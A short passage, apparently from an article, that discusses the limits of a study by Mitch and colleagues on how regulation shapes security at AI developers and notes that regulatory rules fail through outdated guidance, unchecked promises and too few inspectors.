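Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regime produced the best security, because little public data exists on how well regulated companies resist attacks. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their study is therefore better evidence of how rules fail (through outdated guidance, unchecked promises and too few inspectors) than of how much any particular rule would improve an AI developer's security.
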